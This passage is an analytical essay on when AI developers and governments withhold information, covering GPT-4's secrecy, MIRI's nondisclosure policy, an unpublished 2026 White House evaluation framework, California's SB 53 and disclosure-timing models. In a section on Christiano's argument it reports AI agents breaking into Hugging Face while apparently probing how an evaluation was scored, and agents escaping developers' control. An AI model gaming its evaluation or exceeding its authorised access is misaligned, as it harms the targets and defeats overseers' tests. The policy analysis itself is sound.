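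Safety is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. Training a model like GPT-4 was so expensive that a criminal who learned its architecture could have done nothing with it. The readers who could have used it were rival developers, so the safety argument for withholding it has to be that they would build similar models sooner and less carefully.

OpenAI did have this worry. In the safety document that accompanied the report, it called the problem "acceleration risk" and said forecasters had predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would both reduce the risk. OpenAI added that quiet publicity may achieve little once people can use a new capability for themselves. It gave paying ChatGPT users access to GPT-4 on the day it published the report, so rivals could see what was achievable without being shown how OpenAI had done it.

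Of the details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, the training data is the hardest to justify withholding on safety grounds. A list of the books and websites in it would hardly help anyone misuse the model, but it might help competitors or authors who wanted to sue. Outsiders also needed the data to check whether the exam questions used to test GPT-4 were in it. OpenAI ran that check itself and reported little effect on most scores. When The Verge asked about the data, Sutskever replied that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size.

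OpenAI also wrote that it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to balance secrecy against scientific value, but it didn't name them or set a date. When it retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, it still hadn't published the model's size. Four months later it released two open-weight models and disclosed the size and architecture of both. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, had predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that releasing AI models openly was unwise.

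### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Other developers withhold similar facts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses about the resources that went into a model, the model itself, or its distribution and use. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers relied on what companies had already published. They have since invited companies to submit information, which counts only if it becomes public.

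The average score was 37 in 2023, when OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4. It rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Some of that fall comes from new indicators and from the inclusion of companies scored for the first time, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

The index doesn't measure motives, but commercial and legal worries explain the gaps in disclosure better than fear of misuse does. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Figures on how many people use a chatbot for medical advice, for example, would be almost useless to an attacker. If fear of misuse were the main reason for secrecy, we would expect companies to be fairly open about such figures and most secretive about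 dangerous abilities. IBM's score also shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM's models are less capable than the leading ones and it may have fewer secrets worth keeping.

### MIRI's secrecy by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had no product to protect. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the aim of speeding up the development of advanced AI, and some years later turned to studying how to keep such AI from harming humanity. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most new results internal unless they explicitly decided to release one, usually because they expected its release to help safety.

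Soares feared that MIRI's research, which aimed to understand intelligence thoroughly enough to build it safely, might also help other people build it unsafely and sooner. In Bostrom's vocabulary this is an idea hazard, since a well-equipped laboratory might need only the principle. Soares also argued that researchers think more freely if they don't have to judge whether each new idea is safe to share while they are still working.

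The fear of speeding up AI justifies withholding results that would help AI developers, but not the harmless results that MIRI's default also kept private until someone took the trouble to clear them. Soares's point about free thinking partly answers this objection, because he wanted to spare researchers the distraction of sorting ideas as they arise. But although MIRI had no commercial motive, its secrecy did shield it from criticism, because outside researchers couldn't correct mistakes in work they never saw and donors had less to judge the institute by.

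Worries about attention can also extend to information with no technical content. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in 2021 that she had been discouraged from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that serious discussion of the question would make such AI arrive sooner. This is one former employee's account, and it covers the period before the announcement, so it can't show how MIRI applied the later policy.

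In December 2020 MIRI reported that the main research it began in 2017, and mostly kept private, had largely failed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in that research to make it the priority. By January 2024 MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and in September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Going public was consistent with the earlier caution, because a warning that AI is dangerous needn't contain any idea for building it.

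The failure doesn't settle whether the secrecy was wise, because nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the failed work contained anything an AI company could have used. The case is still a useful comparison because it shows that people sometimes withhold AI research because they fear its consequences, even when they have nothing to gain commercially.

### The White House's unpublished framework

A government has no product to protect either, but it has to answer to opponents and courts. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the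 government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and would help choose those partners. The order does not classify the framework.

White House officials finished their AI model evaluation framework on time but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes one official as saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which doesn't explain the decision. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details, and the White House declined to comment. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding advice from outside experts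 or doing something else.

The government gave a formal reason almost three months later, because of a lawsuit. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and sued on 1 September. In its announcement of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group objected that the administration had disclosed neither the participating companies nor its legal authority. The government still refused to produce key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

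Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, gives the fullest description of the refusal in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. The office stated that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice, as well as a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

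The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, but in August an official defended withholding the framework by talking about unclassified material. The official may have been speaking loosely. If officials classified the document afterwards, the danger could still be real, but it may not have been why they originally decided not to publish it.

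Security is a good reason for withholding some of these records. Twenty-eight of them identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, and a foreign intelligence service would welcome a list of organisations that hold unreleased models. The government also treats that list as commercially confidential, because it comes from the AI companies' customer lists. A precise account of how the government stores the models might also help a thief.

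An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing the framework's legal basis. The government withheld the record on that subject, a draft executive order, as a confidential internal document and did not claim that releasing it would be dangerous. The press had also reported much of the framework's general outline within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that officials from several offices would take part in the reviews.

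The critics mostly asked for partial disclosure. Twenty-eight groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

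Smaller companies had the same worry. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that open-weight models appeared to fall outside the framework, and that some of their makers feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies can't prepare for the framework's threshold without knowing what it is, and according to one of Nolan's sources, the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that determine which models it covers.

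Secrecy is still a concern even though participation is voluntary, because developers have reason to treat an invitation to a review as more than a suggestion. Forlini notes that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned.

A Semafor columnist offers a milder explanation, that there isn't much to hide yet because the government is still working out how to evaluate these models. The framework's seven-page length is consistent with that. If the columnist is right, the secrecy protects officials from embarrassment more than the public from attackers, and it prevents outside experts from helping to improve the method.

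### Why mixed motives are hard to detect

In each of these cases, the harm might have happened if the information had come out, so nobody can observe it. The withheld material is also the best evidence of how likely the harm was. For example, an outsider would need to see GPT-4's training method to show that disclosing it would not have been dangerous.

When a developer cites safety as its reason for secrecy, outsiders gain very little evidence about its motive, because a developer with a commercial motive also has a strong incentive to cite safety. Suppose that 95% of developers with a sincere safety reason would cite safety, and that 90% of those with only a commercial motive would too. By Bayes' rule, learning that a developer cites safety multiplies the odds that it is sincere by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. This would raise an initial probability of 50% to about 51%.

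A company that calls a trade secret an information hazard may be telling the truth, since Bostrom's term includes competitiveness hazards. Developers who believe they are more careful than their rivals can go further and call a rival's gain a danger to everyone. That belief might be correct, but it is also very convenient, and they may hold it sincerely without having examined it much.

When a developer has both safety and competitive motives for secrecy, it may be more useful to ask whether either motive alone would have led it to withhold the same facts, rather than which motive is the real one. Sutskever's answer implies that OpenAI would have kept GPT-4's details secret even without safety concerns. MIRI withheld its research although it had no competitors in the market. Most companies leave outsiders to guess, as OpenAI did when it cited both monitoring and competitive advantage as reasons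 for hiding o1's raw reasoning.

### Signs of a pretext

Some conduct is more likely when safety is a pretext for secrecy than when it is the real reason. Such conduct doesn't prove that safety is a pretext, and a developer can often give a good explanation for it.

A developer worried about attention would presumably avoid publicity, but OpenAI publicised GPT-4's exam scores while withholding the data that outsiders needed to check them. Developers can reply that customers have to know what a product does, and that the evidence is sometimes the most dangerous part, most clearly when it is a working attack on unrepaired software. That reply is much weaker for evidence that would help nobody do harm, such as the overlap between an exam and the training data. When the evidence is dangerous, a developer can show it to an independent tester or publish a hash of it, as Anthropic did for some of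 its unrepaired flaws.

A developer that keeps a danger from the public has a much better claim to be acting on safety if it reports the danger to officials. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the people responsible for defence need to know quickly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that such a finding should reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. It criticises Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, because for a time outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model at all.

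The developer's best reply is that officials can leak, and that there may be no suitable office to tell. The second point has some basis in the United States. According to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report published in Spanish by N+, the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why.

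When a government keeps the secret, the corresponding question is whether it has told the legislature. On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, and four Democratic colleagues pressed the Trump administration about its standards for judging AI models, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). As vice chair, Warner can receive classified briefings, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain why he had to ask.

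**Giving no end date.** Kaminsky and Mozilla planned to keep details private only until users had time to install a fix. OpenAI gave no date for releasing GPT-4's details, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no indication of when the administration might publish its framework. A developer can fairly answer that some information, such as a recipe for a pathogen, may be as harmful in ten years as it is today. It could still commit to reviewing the decision every year, or name a condition for release, such as the appearance of an equally capable open-weight model. Refusing to do either is more suspicious than giving no date.

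Some developers and officials withhold harmless facts along with dangerous ones. The low scores for usage data in the Transparency Index and the White House's claim that it couldn't release any part of 60 pages are examples. The best defense of this practice is that several harmless facts may add up to a dangerous one. Developers who rely on this argument should be able to show an independent reviewer how the facts combine. Withholding only the dangerous facts can also draw attention to them. Flyorov learned something from missing papers because physicists had published freely until then, and a reader who sees one paragraph blacked out knows where to look. A blanket rule avoids that, but it also hides a great deal that the public could safely know.

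The signs aren't independent, so counting them overstates the evidence. A company with very cautious lawyers, for example, may show all four whatever its motive. Suppose each sign is twice as common when safety is a pretext as when it is sincere. Four independent signs would raise the odds of a pretext from even to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But if the signs always occur together, seeing all four is no more informative than seeing one, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

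### California's rule on redactions

California has tried to make developers give reasons that someone can check. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most compute-intensive models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

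A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of what it removed and justify the removal in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law allows developers to redact trade secrets, so a developer can admit to a commercial motive and has less need to describe the secret as a safety matter. Because the developer keeps the original, an investigator may later be able to compare the justification with the redacted text. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries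 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so officials receive some information that the public doesn't see.

The dispute over the White House framework suggests what a mandatory description can achieve. The government had to list each record it withheld, with its date, its length and the legal ground for withholding it. The public learned from this that the framework is seven pages long and that the government defends different records on different grounds, which critics can now dispute one at a time. However, Protect Democracy could sue the government, while under SB 53 only the attorney general can sue over a bad redaction.

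The law requires developers to justify redactions only in documents that it requires, and it doesn't require them to publish a model's architecture or training method. OpenAI could therefore leave out the same details it withheld about GPT-4 today without marking a redaction or justifying it. The requirement to justify is also weaker when a developer claims that a fuller explanation would reveal the secret, the claim outsiders are least able to test.

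So far in 2026, disputes have mainly been about companies' conduct rather than their redactions. In February, according to Fortune, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make the allegation only because it could compare the published framework with what the company did. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on a redaction yet, so nobody knows how specific a justification has to be, or whether the words "trade secrets and public safety" would be enough.

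## When an AI developer should keep quiet about a capability

Even a developer with no commercial motive has to decide whether disclosing a dangerous capability will do more harm than hiding it. Lewis and colleagues' sensible principle is that disclosure should disadvantage bad actors as much as possible relative to good ones. To apply it, a developer has to estimate who would use the information and how soon they would have got it anyway.

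### Who could use the information

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for making those estimates. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, when many researchers used arguments from computer security to defend full publication. Two master's students at Brown University had copied the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the comparison with software flaws.

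Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers would have learned anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. They exclude the argument, common among researchers, that another group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make. Joliot published in 1939 partly because he doubted that other physicists would keep quiet, and his decision gave them less reason to do so.

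Another factor in the framework is whether attackers can use what they learn. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Which people fall in that zone depends on what the developer releases. A new idea mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it, while working code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one. News alone that a capability exists should therefore mostly help experts. However, if a model that anyone can download already has the capability, a novice may only need to know what to ask for.

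The decision also depends on whether defenders can do anything about the danger. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. Locksmiths called a researcher irresponsible when he showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often exploits something just as hard to change. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, relied on the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Software might detect fake voices, but using it would mean monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices.

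Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing in 2020, when people worried mainly about fake text and voices. Their conclusion applies less well to a model like Mythos Preview, because its risks are to software, which defenders are best at repairing. They deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so a result that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

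### How long a secret has to last

A developer that keeps quiet while others make repairs needs the secret to outlast the repairs. Suppose that others discover the capability independently at an average rate of λ times a year, and that the repairs take *T* years. If we divide *T* into *n* short intervals, the chance of no discovery in any one of them is about 1 − λ*T*/*n*. The chance of no discovery in all of them is (1 − λ*T*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches *e*^(−λ*T*) as the intervals get shorter. The chance that silence fails is therefore

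1 − *e*^(−λ*T*)

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. If others would discover the capability about once in ten years (λ = 0.1) and repairs take three months (*T* = 0.25), the chance of failure is about 2.5%. The developer can tell only the people who make the repairs, and they will almost certainly finish in time. If others would discover it about four times a year (λ = 4), the chance of failure over the same three months is about 63%. Defenders then need a warning at once, because they will probably face the capability before they are ready.

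If a developer deliberates for three months before telling any defenders, repairs start three months later. With λ = 4, that delay raises the chance of failure from 63% to 86%. With λ = 0.1, it raises the chance from 2.5% to only 4.9%, so the developer has time to check its findings first.

A public announcement may raise λ by showing people what to look for, and shorten *T* by getting more people to work on repairs. Because the formula depends only on the product λ*T*, an announcement helps only if it shortens the repairs by a larger factor than it speeds up discovery. If hardly anyone is looking, an announcement might triple λ from 0.1 to 0.3. Even if it also halved the repair time, the chance of failure would rise from 2.5% to 3.7%. If several groups are already close, the announcement might raise λ only from 4 to 5, and halving the repair time would then cut the chance of failure from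 63% to 46%.

Developers rarely know λ, but they can estimate it roughly from how quickly rivals catch up. If we treat Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models as the average wait, λ is 3 a year, and a three-month silence fails about 53% of the time. But a constant rate describes catching up poorly, because a rival is unlikely to catch up in the first week and very likely to have caught up after a year. The formula therefore overstates the risk of short silences and understates the risk of long ones.

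The formula also counts every independent discovery as a failure, although the discoverer may be a security researcher who reports it. It leaves out the size of the harm, and a 2.5% chance of a pandemic is far worse than a 63% chance of more spam. Anyone the developer tells might leak the secret, which raises λ. Repairs may never be complete, since a quarter of the DNS servers in Faber's study remained vulnerable, and if no repair is possible, silence can only postpone the problem.

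### Choices between silence and publicity

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, treat what a developer releases, when, and to whom as separate choices. They also observe that researchers don't run a media campaign for every paper. A developer can put a finding in a technical report without promoting it, which may matter a great deal if the main worry is drawing attention to the capability. The table lists the main options, from most to least secretive.

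| Choice | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody outside the company | The developer can remove the danger itself | Nobody else prepares for a rival's version |
| Tell a government clearinghouse | The developer doesn't know who all the defenders are | The office may leak, or lack the expertise to judge reports |
| Tell the affected companies | A few companies can make the whole repair | The developer may overlook smaller companies |
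| Announce the class of risk | There are too many defenders to contact privately | Attackers and rivals hear too |
| Announce after the repair | The repair is quick and reaches nearly everyone | The public can't take precautions in the meantime |
| Publish everything | Attackers already know, and defenders need the details | Nobody can take the details back |

A developer can combine these choices, as Anthropic did when it gave its Glasswing partners access and told everyone else about the general danger.

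A clearinghouse would extend coordinated disclosure from software flaws to AI capabilities. Developers, hired testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to one government office. Its staff would judge how serious each report was and pass the important ones to whoever could respond. For example, if a developer found during training that its model could hack into power stations, the office would alert the national cybersecurity agency. While the agency checked the result, the developer would guard the model more closely, then use it to help operators find and fix flaws in their systems. This gives defenders time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get hold of a model that has it.

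Companies may hesitate to report a dangerous capability to the government because a leak could expose their trade secrets or damage their reputations. If the rules define such capabilities vaguely, nervous companies may report everything, giving the office more reports than it can handle, while others report too little. Confirming a result can also be illegal, for instance if a model infers classified nuclear information. Atanda and colleagues report a warning from one of their experts that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even when officials share it only with those who need to know.

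### What American law already requires

In the United States, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability can still largely decide whom to tell. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report some test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

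Some states have gone further. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. But an incident usually means that something has gone wrong, so a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a well-controlled test may have no incident to report. California comes closer to requiring a report in that situation because large developers must send risk summaries to state officials, but these summaries are not immediate alerts about particular capabilities. California is still working out how to implement its law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect its choices to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

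A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 25 June would fill the gap by making developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill. CNA reports that the draft would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic's draft would also create a national duty for developers to report major safety incidents to the department, but it would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

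### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers know about the same capability, any one of them can reveal it to everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many disclosures even if everyone means well.

Imagine that five developers have discovered a capability and that announcing it would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer estimates the value independently, with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and makes an announcement if the estimate is above zero. Each has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to announce. The chance that at least one of them does so is

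1 − 0.84⁵

or about 58%. None of the five is selfish or biased in either direction, but the most optimistic of them decides for the whole group.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible and at first decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was building a bomb, though he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project, but this probably overstates his role, since George Thomson had also decided to warn the government in 1939.

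The same kind of error can suppress a useful warning. Suppose the true value of publishing is +1, and five managers, from research, security, law, policy and communications, each have a veto. With the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks the warning, because the most pessimistic manager decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed. It also applies to a developer that alone knows about a capability, because a decision to conceal it affects everyone who might have benefited, and nobody else can correct a mistake.

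If the five managers voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. Voting is harder for separate companies, because a developer can't consult the others without telling them about the capability, and whether to tell them may be the question in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest imagining how a majority would vote, or demanding a stronger case before acting alone. In one version of their model, a person who alone can act should do so whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero, but should require an estimate of at least 0.54 if one other person could also act, and about 1 if three others could. A manager with a veto should similarly ask whether their objection would still seem strong enough if all four colleagues disagreed.

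Voting corrects independent errors but not shared ones. AI companies all have commercial reasons to be secretive, so a vote among them could confirm a shared bias. Bostrom and colleagues discuss giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, which would help but is impractical for a secret. Consulting a few outsiders who gain nothing from secrecy is more realistic.

Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse does much harm. Bostrom and colleagues admit that greater conformity might not have improved history, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the rebels who turned out to be right better than those who did damage, which is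 plausible but hard to check.

### The case for telling people what models can do

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped start ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argues that the group should publish more of what it finds, even if this attracts more investment in AI. He thinks that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security. They may also rely on precautions that don't work, for example because they wrongly assume a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also need this information, because they respond largely to what AI can do.

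He expects rivals to gain less than the public from this information, because people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do. He also thinks speeding up progress does less harm than it seems to, because some of today's extra investment uses up easy improvements that someone would have made later. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day now, through better AI agents (models that carry out tasks step by step), slows it by half a day later. He values a day at that later stage at least twice as highly, because researchers will have more powerful systems to study, so the later slowdown at least makes up for the earlier speedup (0.5 × 2 = 1). Overall, his "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times the harm from the acceleration.

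That ratio is little help in judging attention hazards. Christiano is mainly concerned with AI systems taking control from people, and the harm he counts is faster progress, not help for human attackers. His ratio could be right for a model's skill at planning and badly wrong for its skill at designing a toxin. Even ARC Evals was more cautious. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built.

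In 2023 he thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, the successor to ARC Evals, reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. This weakens his case that faster progress in agents is nearly harmless, but it supports his main point, because people who underestimate agents can't prepare for such behaviour.

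The evidence that disclosure leads to political action is mixed. CNA reports that AI security became a hot topic after companies revealed that agents had escaped their control, so disclosure can evidently get politicians' attention. But those disclosures described actual incidents and still hadn't produced a federal law. A dry account of test results would probably have less influence. Even so, nobody can regulate a capability they have never heard of, and outside experts can't check a developer's claim to have a danger under control if they don't know the danger exists.

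Christiano argues that no option is safe by default, because limiting what the public understands could itself be catastrophic. Developers who see silence as the cautious choice tend to overlook this risk.

### The case for hiding that a capability exists

Christiano's argument is weakest when attackers lack only the idea. Suppose a developer discovers that a popular open-weight model, already on many thousands of computers, will help with something extremely harmful if asked in an unexpected way. Nobody can withdraw those copies. The Goldilocks zone includes almost anyone with a computer, and even a vague announcement would encourage people to try. If there is also no defence, the public could do nothing useful with the warning.

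Staying silent also lets the developer change its mind later, which it couldn't do after an announcement. Delay helps even without a repair. If λ is 0.1 per year, others will take ten years on average to find the same trick. By then, somebody may have invented a defence, or most people may have stopped using the model.

This is a strong case for concealment, but it depends on the developer being right that few people will find the trick and that no defence exists. A developer that consults nobody would struggle to judge either. Even at λ = 0.1, there is a 63% chance that someone else discovers the trick within ten years, and defenders who have never heard of it would then have to start from nothing. So it would be better to hide the capability from the public but tell a few officials and specialists who can look for a defence. The case for hiding it from them too is much weaker, unless the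 developer has good reason to think they would leak it.

### RAND's risk matrix

The RAND biosecurity framework described earlier gives researchers a routine for making such judgements. Before a project starts, they fill in a ten-question form, which takes less than half an hour. If the project goes ahead, they answer 16 more detailed questions within eight weeks or by the project's midpoint, whichever is sooner. They repeat both forms before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard. The first question covers attention hazards as well as new discoveries, because researchers must say whether the project might amplify a hazard that people already know about.

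The five-point scores for likelihood and consequences determine a recommended action. In Atanda and colleagues' example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is an intermediate risk, so the researchers should publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. If the risk is high, they should share results only with people who need them, and if it is critical, they shouldn't do the research.

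Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix handles small probabilities poorly, because it puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same category. For an event that would kill a million people, those chances amount to 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly for unlikely but very severe events, which are the AI risks that worry people most.

The matrix also omits λ. Researchers answer questions about how well others could prevent or detect misuse, but the scores don't show whether a defence will be ready before somebody else makes the discovery. An independent group may advise on difficult cases, but the organisation's leaders make the final decision, so an AI company that adopted the scheme unchanged would be judging its own reasons for secrecy. The forms would still give a regulator or auditor a dated record of those reasons.

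### The procedure applied to an invented capability

Putting these ideas together gives a developer six things to do:

1. Estimate how soon others would discover the capability without being told.
2. Work out who could do harm if they learned only that it exists.
3. Find out who can repair the weakness, what they need to know and how long they will take.
4. Tell the smallest group that can finish the repair, and tell more people if that group would be too slow.
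5. Ask someone who gains nothing from secrecy to check the decision.
6. Set a date or a condition for telling the public.

Suppose a developer's unreleased model can take control of a pump controller used in 400 water-treatment plants. The developer expects a rival's model to match it in about a year, so it sets λ at 1. Publicly available models fail at the task even when testers tell them which controller to examine, so a novice who heard about the capability could do nothing with that information. A skilled team might find the flaw without AI if it knew which manufacturer to look at. The manufacturer needs a month to write a patch, and the plants need another five to install it, so *T* is 0.5.

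On those figures, silence towards the public has a 39% chance of failing before the repairs are complete. That is uncomfortably high for drinking water, and spending three months on internal review first would raise it to 53%. The developer should therefore tell the manufacturer and the national cybersecurity agency immediately, but not announce it publicly yet. An announcement might double λ, which would raise the chance of failure to 63%, and it wouldn't help the manufacturer write the patch faster. Once the patch is ready, the manufacturer can telephone all 400 plants to explain why it is urgent, since operators are slow to install unexplained updates.

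The answer changes if the same controller is in 40,000 apartment buildings whose owners the manufacturer can't trace. Private warnings might take three years to reach enough of them, and silence would fail 95% of the time. If a public announcement doubled λ but got the repairs done in six months, the chance of failure would be 63%. That is still bad but clearly better, so the developer should announce the flaw as soon as a patch is available.

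The developer's figure for λ is little more than a guess. For the water plants, a λ of 0.2 would make the chance of failure about 10%, and a λ of 4 would make it 86%. The developer should tell the manufacturer at once in either case, so it doesn't need a precise estimate to take the most important step. At the higher figure, it should also have a public warning ready in case a rival announces the capability first.

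Before settling on this plan, the developer could describe the situation to an outside security expert without naming the manufacturer, and ask whether the expert would also hold back the public announcement. It could promise to publish an account once 90% of the plants have installed the patch or after six months, whichever comes first. The account should say that the model can break into industrial equipment, because other manufacturers need to check their own products and regulators need to know before the developer releases the model.
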